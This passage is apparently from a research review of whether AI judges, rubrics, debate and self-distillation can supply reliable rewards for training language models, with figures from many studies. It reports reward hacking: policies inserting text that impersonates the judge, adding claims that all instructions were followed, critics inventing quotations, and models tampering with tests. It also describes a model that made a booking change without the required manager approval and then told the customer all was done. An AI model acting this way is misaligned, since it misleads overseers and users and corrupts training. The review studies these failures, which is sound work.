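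After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,000 prompts with such rubrics, the share of criteria it met on unseen prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points. Training an agent on rubric rewards in a simulated company also raised its scores on three outside tests of tool use by 4.5 to 7.4 points. Those tests largely use programs to check results, so pleasing a judge would not have been enough. Surge AI has a commercial interest in these findings, but they are some of the better evidence that rubric rewards can teach agents skills that transfer beyond training.

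The judge may not need to be an expert. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a judge with rubrics to choose which attempts a software agent should learn from, and found that strong verification ability was enough, even without expert-level skill. However, the agent learned by imitating the chosen attempts, which gave it much less opportunity to exploit the judge than reinforcement learning would.

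### Which mistakes matter

No judge will be right about everything, but its errors do the most damage among the answers it scores highly. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard result about training with a KL penalty. If the penalty has strength λ, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Because this factor grows exponentially with reward, low-scoring answers almost disappear, and it hardly matters whether the reward ranks them correctly.

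Their theorem makes this exact. Rank all the answers that the starting policy might give by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose that the reward puts them in a different order. Let *q*(*u*) be the true rank of the answer that the reward places at rank *u*. The probability that the trained policy's answer beats a random answer from the starting policy is

$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\lambda}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\lambda}\, du}$$

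The KL divergence depends only on λ, so different kinds of error can be compared at the same distance from the starting policy. With λ = 0.1, the KL is 1.3 nats and a perfect reward gives a win rate of 90%. Reversing the reward's ranking of the worse half of the answers leaves the win rate at 90%, but reversing its ranking of the better half lowers it to 60%. Reversing the better half also causes overoptimization. The win rate peaks at about 63% under a stronger penalty and falls towards 50% as the penalty weakens, because the policy increasingly gives the middling answers that the reward ranks highest.

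The theorem both supports and weakens the case that judges will keep pace. A judge can be very bad at ranking poor answers and still train a good policy. But as the policy improves, answers that used to be exceptional become ordinary, and the judge has to make finer distinctions among better answers. The theorem also assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a judge that handles most bad answers correctly but gives full marks to one containing a string of nonsense. This is the kind of failure that most worries people who expect exploitation to outpace judges.

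Zhang and colleagues turned the theorem into a procedure for writing rubrics:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric for the prompt.
2. Strong models supply a pool of answers, 16 per prompt in the largest version, and a judge scores them with the rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 examines the two top-scoring answers, identifies what distinguishes them, and adds or sharpens criteria accordingly.
4. The judge scores the pool again with the new rubric, and the process repeats.

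Two excellent answers about a patient with alarming symptoms received the same score until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer mentioned such imaging.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. With the first rubrics, the policy won 21.7% of comparisons, fewer than the 25.8% it won after only imitating strong answers. With the refined rubrics it won 34.4%, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.3004 to 0.3513. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics did not decline until late in training.

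The refined rubrics were still unreliable on the distinctions that matter most under the theorem. On pairs of answers from the stronger model, they agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%. Ties counted as errors, so 47.9% is not necessarily worse than guessing. On weaker answers, they agreed 69.8% of the time. The workflow also relied on answers from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was much more capable than the policy. A company at the frontier would have to get its best examples from its own model, by having it reason for longer or rewrite its drafts.

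### Training the judge

An AI judge can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), even when the policy's task has no answer key. Experts mark a fixed number of answers, and a program rewards the judge according to how closely its marks match theirs. The judge then marks the hundreds of thousands of answers that the policy produces.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a judge to grade answers to complicated instructions, such as a request for five to eight hikes, each in its own section and ordered by duration. Experts marked whether each answer met each criterion and explained why. The researchers first trained the judge to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more. The judge reasoned about each criterion before giving a verdict, and its reward was the proportion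 of its verdicts that matched the expert's.

F1 measures agreement by combining the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Llama 4 Maverick, the untrained judge, had an F1 of 0.515 on answers outside the training set. Imitation raised this to 0.656, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

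The policy was also Llama 4 Maverick, so it started with the same blind spots as the judge, but only the judge had the advantage of the experts' marks. Training against this judge raised the share of answers that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, as graded by o3-mini, which played no part in the rewards. Early in the project, policies had learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to their answers. The researchers report that the trained judge was harder to fool than the untrained one, and that two extra criteria, against self-praise and unfinished answers, stopped the problem. They give examples but no rates. With an F1 of 0.728, the judge still gives many wrong verdicts, which a policy could learn to exploit in a longer run.

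Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* trains a judge on answers sampled from the policy it will later reward. A teacher model grades the answers, and the judge learns through reinforcement learning to reproduce those grades after reasoning in writing. The judge then supplies the rewards for training the policy. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and a 32-billion-parameter judge, training the judge this way raised its accuracy by 10 percentage points. The resulting policy did better than policies trained with a larger judge that had no such training.

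When the judge and the policy each had 1.7 billion parameters, training the judge brought no improvement over prompting alone. Meta's researchers conclude that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy. That would be a problem for a company at the frontier, which may have no stronger model to use as a judge. But He and colleagues' judge improved a great deal although it was the same model as its policy. It had far more than 1.7 billion parameters and learned from human experts, and either difference could explain the result. If the experts explain it, frontier companies can still improve their judges but will have to keep paying for human marks.

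Developers may have to retrain their judges repeatedly. Meta's researchers also trained 32-billion-parameter judges on answers from other models, one weaker than the policy and one stronger. These judges became more accurate on the kind of answers they trained on, but using them as rewards did not produce a better policy. So a judge's training seems to go out of date as the policy changes, and its score on a fixed benchmark may not reflect this.

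### What developers have disclosed

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, keeps its judge from becoming outdated by improving it along with the policy. Breunig's *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* explains how the company trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 to write. Moonshot first taught the model to judge by training it on human preference data. During reinforcement learning, one copy of K2 wrote answers and another compared them in pairs. The model also trained on tasks with mechanical verifiers, and Moonshot continually updated the judge so that lessons from those tasks would carry over to its less objective judgments.

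The judge worked from three rubrics. The core rubric covered clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone. A second, purely defensive rubric barred answers from opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer was good. Human annotators wrote the third for particular contexts, and Moonshot has not published it. The company acknowledges that K2 can sound confident even when a question is ambiguous, because the rubrics favour directness and discourage hedging. Each criterion may have worked as intended while the rubrics together still rewarded something users might not want.

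K2 topped a creative-writing leaderboard for a time, but an AI judge scores that leaderboard. Moonshot's account shows a large developer found the method worth using. It doesn't show how much the method added, or whether more training would have made the writing worse.

Other developers have since disclosed similar methods. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's technical report describes rubric-guided training data and a judge, which DeepSeek calls a generative reward model, for tasks that are hard to verify. Breunig notes that DeepSeek had earlier cited reward hacking as a reason to avoid AI evaluation in training its R1 model. The report on GLM-5, another Chinese model, lists criteria for conversation and role-play that include creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey cautions that developers often only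 partly document these practices, so outsiders can't tell how long the runs lasted or whether quality peaked before they ended.

### Critics and debate

A developer can leave the judge unchanged and add a critic model, which reads the policy's answer and points out possible errors for the judge to consider before deciding. In a debate, the policy and the critic argue against each other to persuade the judge. Checking an error that someone else has pointed out is often easy, even when finding it takes great skill. If the critic is as capable as the policy, its help should improve as the policy does.

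*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training any of the models. In the baseline, the model that produced an answer also argued for it, with no critic. Adding a critic made the judge's verdicts substantially more accurate in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This would be useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy a mistake, while rejecting a right one only wastes a good example.

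The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges tended to summarize its objections without checking them. This is a measurable version of the objection about shared blind spots, since a critic that misses the same errors as the judge adds nothing. Developers can test for this before training starts, at least where there is an answer key. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis. They also found that a single critique, which requires less computation, helped as much as a full debate.

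Training is a harder test for a judge because the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. This happened in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues once the policy outgrew a weaker judge. Another version of the experiment added debate, with one model acting as both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without a critic, which recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to the imperfect judge. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of declining, and on tasks with no answer key that stability matters more than the extra two points.

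Without a critic, the solver also learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. This habit did not take hold when the solver was trained with a critic.

But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap them at 150 words or fewer. They think that without such restrictions, debate training leads to judge hacking by default. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply in a further round largely made up for the weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies, but they hadn't trained their models to win debates through thousands of attempts.

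Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests a limit to what critics can do. They used an answer key to train the critic in two ways. It learned to accurately classify solutions as correct or incorrect, but it made slow progress when trained to convince the judge of the right verdict. A critic that can identify correct solutions may still fail to convince the judge, so a weak judge can remain the limit even as critics improve.

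All these tasks had right answers, and Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate works without them. A critic can show that an equation doesn't follow from the previous line, but will find it harder to show that a research question is dull, and easier to make a plausible case against a good one. Critics also have to keep up with the work they criticize. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which found that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticize. They also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did best of four methods for supervising a stronger model, though all four worked less well as the supervised model grew stronger.

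### What the view predicts

If AI judges and rubrics do keep pace, each new generation of policies should train against judges of its own generation for at least as many useful steps as earlier generations did. The gains from self-judging should also keep growing with model size well beyond the 14 billion parameters that Motwani and colleagues tested. If those gains shrink in larger models, an advantage at judging probably can't sustain training at the frontier.

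Judges' agreement with experts should not fall as policies improve, including on the policies' best answers. Average agreement across all answers could hide a failure, because judges might get better at spotting poor work while losing the ability to tell good from excellent. Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that such a judge would provide a worse reward even as its average accuracy rose.

Finally, the cost of keeping judges up to date has to stay manageable. He et al. needed experts to mark answers to about 19,000 prompts for one judge and one kind of task. If the next generation of judges needs a similar number, developers can easily afford it. But if each generation needs ten times as many, and the work is harder to assess, so that fewer experts can mark it and each takes longer, the supply of expert judgment could limit training even if judges could keep pace in principle.

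## The case that the main limit lies elsewhere

Better judges will speed up progress only if the reward is the bottleneck in training, and some researchers doubt that it is. Some expect models to learn general skills from tasks that programs can check, so that judges would be needed only for final refinements. Others expect a shortage of tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly, or point out that a single score carries very little information about a long piece of work. Some methods also try to avoid using a judge, either by converting open-ended work into checkable work or by having a model learn from a copy of itself that has more information.

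### The bet on checkable tasks

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), describes a bet by the leading AI companies that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of simulated settings, will learn to solve problems in general. It would recover from mistakes and keep making progress for weeks on an ambiguous assignment. If these skills carried over to work that no program can check, developers would need learned rewards only for matters such as tone and taste.

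OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, may be an early example. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert notes that OpenAI trained it on tasks requiring a browser and Python, using the same methods as for its reasoning model o1. He infers that training made the model more reliable at the separate steps of research, and that prompting and longer running times turned those steps into whole reports. If so, nobody had to score a finished report. But Lambert also thinks that judging such a report is ultimately closer to measuring human preference than to checking a fact. He sees a clearer path for reinforcement learning in returning to human preferences than in moving to harder checkable tasks.

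Patel is unsure how far the skills will carry over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was explaining why performance drops on long inputs, which is a narrower problem than failing to run a long project.

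If the bet is right, a policy trained only with mechanical verifiers should keep writing better reports and legal memos, as rated by blinded experts, and adding a stronger judge to its training should make little difference. The bet would be failing if scores on checkable tasks kept rising while the experts' ratings levelled off.

### Tasks a model can attempt thousands of times

Karpathy called verifiability the feature that best predicts which tasks AI will master, in a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog in November 2025. For a task to be verifiable, he said, a model must be able to start each attempt from the same point and make many attempts, and an automated process must reward each one. Earlier that year, the AI researcher Jason Wei had proposed a "verifier's law": the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

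Only the last of Karpathy's conditions concerns the reward. Patel argues that the other two matter just as much, and calls a task that meets them "grindable". His example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications. The results are easy to check, for example by seeing whether the model ordered the right item on Etsy. Yet models have improved at computer use much more slowly than at coding. A developer can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots that practised on its checkout page. Developers have to build imitations of such sites instead, which takes a lot of work.

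The example doesn't isolate the effect of repeatable attempts, because Patel lists other likely causes. Models see much less good visual material than text in their initial training, and an hour of video takes up around a million tokens. But his explanation suggests a clear test. He expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate imitations of applications by itself. If that progress comes without any change in how developers score the results, a shortage of attempts was probably the main obstacle.

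Courts and markets are hard to simulate. A lawsuit may take years to reach a verdict, and the lawyers can't rerun it with a different opening statement to find out what won the case. By comparison, Gunjal and colleagues' medical policy got 16 attempts at every question, each scored within moments. Patel concludes that models will need much better sample efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from a few examples. A perfect reward model would hardly help in these fields, because the true outcomes are already available but too few to learn from.

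That holds as long as training uses real outcomes. A shortage of real attempts can make developers more dependent on learned rewards. For example, a developer who can't wait for real verdicts could have the model argue before a simulated jury, but the reward would then in effect be a learned one, only as good as the simulation's prediction of what real jurors would do. Patel suggests something similar called "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of the work it meets and practises in them. He compares this to EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a novice human after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it imagines dozens of games for every step of the real one. Patel calls the idea speculative, since the world is much harder to simulate than a game. If a simulated customer agrees to buy too easily, the policy will learn a sales pitch that fails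 with real customers.

Day trading, another of Patel's examples, helps separate the two explanations because profit is an exact score that requires no judge. If learned rewards were the only serious obstacle to training, models should quickly become good traders. On Patel's account, they will struggle until they can learn from far fewer trades.

### One score for a million tokens

Long tasks also provide little information per unit of computation. Toby Ord estimates the amount in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the AI governance group Oxford AIGI. In pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, the model gets feedback on its prediction at every token. Each token is one of roughly 100,000 possibilities, so it can convey at most about 16 bits. Ord estimates that the actual figure is about 3 bits for most of pre-training,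 because most tokens are fairly predictable from the preceding text.

A pass-or-fail score on a whole task conveys at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where *p* is the probability that the policy succeeds. This equals 1 bit when the policy succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.08 bits at a success rate of 99%, because another success is hardly news. DeepSeek's R1 model used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, which comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that writes a million tokens before anyone scores its work gets less than a millionth of a bit per token, roughly a million times less than in pre-training.

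A pass-or-fail verdict conveys at most one bit, whether it comes from a program or a judge. If a judge gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, its verdict on a task that the policy completes half the time conveys 0.53 bits. Replacing this judge with a perfect one would not quite double the information, whereas lengthening tasks from 10,000 tokens to a million cuts the information per token a hundredfold. Rubrics help only a little, because twenty equally weighted criteria allow 21 possible totals, which convey at most 4.4 bits.

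But the calculation doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors average out over enough attempts, whereas more attempts only teach the policy to exploit a systematic error. So Ord's argument is a reason to expect training on long tasks to be slow and expensive, but it can't show that an inaccurate reward will matter less than the expense.

Ord warns against relying too heavily on the numbers, because they are upper limits and a model may not absorb all the information it receives. Some bits are also more useful than others. It always helps to know whether a task succeeded, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is nearly useless. Lambert notes that researchers once expected to need scores for every step of a mathematical solution, but scoring only the result worked better. He isn't sure this will hold for tasks of 1 million to 100 million tokens. He also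 worries that scarcer scores will make overoptimization worse, because training can change many of the intermediate tokens in ways that are hard to detect. If he is right, the shortage of information and the exploitability of the reward are partly the same problem.

Ord guesses that reinforcement learning has nevertheless done so well because it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems were superhuman at one game, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord therefore expects models to improve at what companies train them on, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era. This is hard to reconcile with the bet on checkable tasks, which depends on skills spreading well beyond the training tasks. If Ord is right, developers will have to train on open-ended work directly and will need a way to score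 it.

### Turning office work into database checks

Another way to avoid judges is to find the part of an open-ended job that leaves a checkable trace. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that does this for customer service and internal support. It includes 507 test tasks at five fictional organizations, among them a hotel chain, an insurer and a bank. An attempt goes as follows:

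1. The system loads a fresh copy of the organization's databases and gives the model tools and a manual of company rules.
2. A second language model plays the customer or employee, and reveals some of the facts only if asked.
3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the databases with the single correct final state.
4. The attempt earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise.

The attempt fails if the agent misses a refund or makes an unwanted change to someone else's booking. Under a weighted rubric, the agent could have made up for either error by doing the easy parts well.

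*ThinkingBox* (2026), a Microsoft post about the system, describes a traveller who asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company rules require a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. A judge that saw only the conversation might well have given this full marks.

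Li and colleagues then used the checks as a reward. They selected 187 training tasks, none of them in the test set, that Qwen3.8-27B was likely to solve between 8% and 90% of the time, so that GRPO would usually have both successes and failures to compare. Fifty training steps raised the success rate on the test tasks from 51.7% to 60.8%. That put the model ahead of Kimi-K3, which has about 100 times as many parameters and scored 57.4%. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, includes results for repeated attempts:

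| Result on 507 test tasks, 20 attempts each | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks solved every time | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

The policy became much more consistent but didn't solve a wider range of tasks. Microsoft's researchers suggest that training concentrated the model on approaches that already worked and may have eliminated some rarer ones. This supports the view that the base model sets the limit, since the reward came mostly from database checks, which left little room for a judge's errors. However, the researchers trained for only 50 steps and excluded the tasks that the model almost never solved, which are the ones that could have taught it something new.

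It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond this kind of work. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's post on the training calls the test tasks out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the training tasks. But the project's own documentation describes them as unseen tasks from the same kinds of workflow, and explicitly does not claim that they are out-of-distribution.

The conversion left out much of what makes office work hard to judge. Li and colleagues required every task to have one correct final state, so they excluded workflows with several defensible resolutions. The hotel task tests whether the model waits for a manager's approval, but not whether the manager ought to give it. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the program doesn't check what the model tells the customer, so a model that issues the right refund but misstates the amount still passes. The other 30 tasks need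 an AI judge, for example to check that a reply doesn't reveal confidential information about a hotel. The simulated customers are always cooperative and never change their minds.

Mechanical verifiers can also be wrong about the part they do check. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The usual check runs the model's query and compares the result with that of a reference query, but two queries can return the same result without meaning the same thing. If a question asks for customers who ordered in 2024 and the test database contains only orders from that year, a query that ignores the date will pass. With a redesigned reward and expert-verified training data, the model became more accurate than humans, who score 93%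 on the benchmark. Frontier models scored in the mid-80s. So the quality of the reward and of the reference answers can matter a great deal even when a program does the scoring. Policies can also exploit such checks, as the coding models described earlier did when they tampered with their tests.

If converting professional work into checkable tasks is the right approach, the checkable share of that work should keep growing, and experts who assess whole assignments should find the results improving. If models instead stopped making database errors but experts kept finding the same poor decisions, conversion would have improved the routine part of the job without reducing the need for a judge.

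### Learning from a better-informed copy

On-policy self-distillation removes the score altogether. The model being trained, called the student, answers a prompt. A teacher, which is the same model with extra information in its input, then reads the student's answer and predicts each next token. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. *DemoPSD* (2026) gives the objective in this form:

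$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *c* is the extra information, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the student's answer up to token *t*. The bar means that training treats the teacher's predictions as fixed. Otherwise training could also lower the loss by moving the teacher's predictions towards the student's and making them depend less on *c*. An answer of 1,000 tokens gives the student 1,000 corrections instead of one score, which partly solves the problem that Ord describes.

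The extra information can be a worked solution or the error messages from a failed program. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses error messages of this kind, and reports that its teacher improves during training. Patel would like the extra information to come from experience on the job. After working with a user for a week, a model has information that the original model lacks, and training could teach the original to act as if it had that information too.

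Some of these methods still depend on the judgment of a person or another model. *MulFeRL* (2026) notes that self-distillation from written feedback needs no external reward model, but its own version uses feedback written by GPT-4o, so a judge's comments replace its score. In Patel's proposal, the user gives the week's work a thumbs up or down, and the model learns from the session only if the rating is positive. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update also drew on such ratings, so this kind of filter could favour sessions in which the model told users what they wanted to hear.

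Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher a rubric. They had noticed that showing a model the rubric for a question raised its score by 31 to 46 percentage points, so they designed their method to train the student to answer as if it had seen the rubric. They trained four Qwen models, with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions, and compared the results with those of GRPO training that used GPT-4o-mini as judge. GPT-5.4 graded both.

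Self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most of these results come from single runs, so Rezaei and colleagues treat the two methods as equally good. But GRPO needed about 1 million calls to the judge in medicine and 1.6 million in science, while self-distillation needed none. Self-distillation also seemed less prone to overoptimization. With the 7-billion-parameter model in medicine, GRPO's score peaked and then fell by 1.3 points, whereas the self-distilled model was still improving at the end. When another language model audited those runs, the share of medical claims that were false rose from 30.5% to 45.1% under GRPO and to 35.1% under self-distillation.

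The comparison changed with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. GRPO then reached 39.2% in science with the 7-billion-parameter model, ahead of self-distillation at 35.9%, so improving the learned reward helped more there than doing without one. In medicine, the two methods were level.

Self-distillation probably resists overoptimization because the student has a fixed target. Once its predictions match the teacher's, it can't improve further on its objective, whereas a policy that maximizes a score can keep searching for answers the judge overrates. However, the student can't be expected to surpass a frozen teacher. The teacher's predictions are also only a proxy for quality. They reflect the base model's interpretation of the rubric, including its errors, and training on them won't teach requirements that the rubric omits.

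The student may also be unable to learn what the teacher knows. A teacher that has seen the right dose can write it down, but a student trained to imitate the teacher may only learn to state a dose confidently. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows that the objective is badly posed when the teacher's predictions depend on information the student can't obtain, and that long training can then become unstable and leak the hidden information into the student's answers. *VASPO* (2026) cites other work that found particular trouble with models that reason before answering. Rezaei and colleagues had a similar problem because their teacher sometimes referred to the rubric while reasoning. Training only on the final answers improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

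In medicine, the student recovered about 20% of the improvement that came from showing the model the rubric. In science, where that improvement was smaller, the student recovered about 11%. Rezaei and colleagues suggest measuring this improvement before training as a rough guide to whether the method will work. Self-distillation can replace learned rewards only if extra information keeps improving the model's answers as tasks become harder. If the model does poor work on a research problem even when shown the criteria, the student can learn little from the teacher.

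## Does the gap grow when models train against current judges?

If exploitation limits training, undeserved credit should make up a growing share of a policy's reward during a run. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured that share. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the two medical runs described earlier, one with GPT-4o-mini as judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, and in two more runs on science questions with the same judges. The training sets had about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts.

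Neither judge is still a frontier model, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, is a reasonable substitute for more expensive models at this kind of grading. In a test on medical answers, it agreed with a panel of three stronger models almost as often as GPT-5 did.

### Counting undeserved credit

The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the panel marked the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

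$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and *w* is the criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited at checkpoint *t*, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. The rate excludes criteria that the judge had already credited, so it reflects what training is adding rather than how the policy already behaved.

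| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things the answers had not done, according to the panel.

The rate can rise because the policy gains more undeserved credits or fewer deserved ones. Progress also slowed under the stronger judge, but the rate did not rise there, so a slowdown alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Even a policy that has stopped learning gains some new credits between checkpoints because its answers vary and the judge is inconsistent, so the 15–28% under the stronger judge isn't all learned exploitation.

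HealthBench gives a check from outside the training data. GPT-4.1 graded the policies' answers to 1,000 of its conversations:

| Training step | Score with GPT-4o-mini as judge | Score with GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained against the weaker judge lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%, but their checkpoint scores give 19%.) The score of the policy trained against the stronger judge was nearly flat from step 300, although they describe it as improving to the end. The policy trained against the weaker judge still finished well above its starting score, so training against a poor judge was better than no training, at least as rubrics measure quality.

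### Larger policies, same mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run on policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, using only the weaker judge. The rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes, so there was no sign in these runs that more capable policies learn to exploit judges faster. The larger policies also earned higher scores from the panel, and the largest had its best panel score at its last checkpoint, step 400. Quality can therefore rise while the share of undeserved credit grows, as long as enough of the remaining credit is deserved.

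The mistakes themselves hardly changed. GPT-5.4 explained why the training judge had gone wrong in each case of undeserved credit across the four main runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation.
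- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or the general topic, in place of the specific claim.

These proportions stayed about the same throughout training, in both fields and under both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge. The policies seem to have learned to write more of the answers that judges already overrate, rather than finding new ways to exploit the judges.

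Haosen Wang's experiments with school mathematics include an example of such an answer. One problem asks how many pictures three people drew altogether. The policy correctly calculated that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution. A developer can write a rule to penalize a string of nonsense or a boast, but a fluent solution with one wrong sum has no telltale sign that a rule could target.

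Exploitation was more dramatic in the mathematics runs by Kenton and colleagues, where the policy learned to impersonate the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge was frozen and only the solutions it read had changed. One possible explanation is that the judge gave a single verdict on each whole solution, and narrow rubric criteria may leave less room for this kind of manipulation. Another is that the policy was more capable than Scale AI's. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

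### A warning that needs no stronger judge

A developer at the frontier has no better panel to consult. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

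Here *x* is the prompt, *C* is the rubric, and |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. The result, called the self-internalization gap, is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had been given the rubric.

The method works because the model writes good answers from the start when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model's answers 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. The score with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so the policy was approaching a fairly fixed target.

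Within each run, the signal's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate anyway, so the timing of the peak is better evidence. In all four runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's own score kept rising until the end or very near it, so it could not have shown when to stop. Across the three sizes of policy trained against the weaker judge, stopping at the signal's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. The signal was therefore accurate, but using it would have prevented only a small loss.

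Any fault in the rubric also carries over to the signal. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the signal was still improving at the end, but the policy had a serious problem that neither the signal nor the rubric scores revealed.

### What a better judge did not fix

Mahmoud and colleagues took the final policy from that run and compared its answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained model. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. The same three models, asked to judge without rubrics, preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (Their published counts, which leave out ties, give 86% and 82%.) The judges without rubrics rated each answer from 1 to 7:

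| Quality rated without a rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

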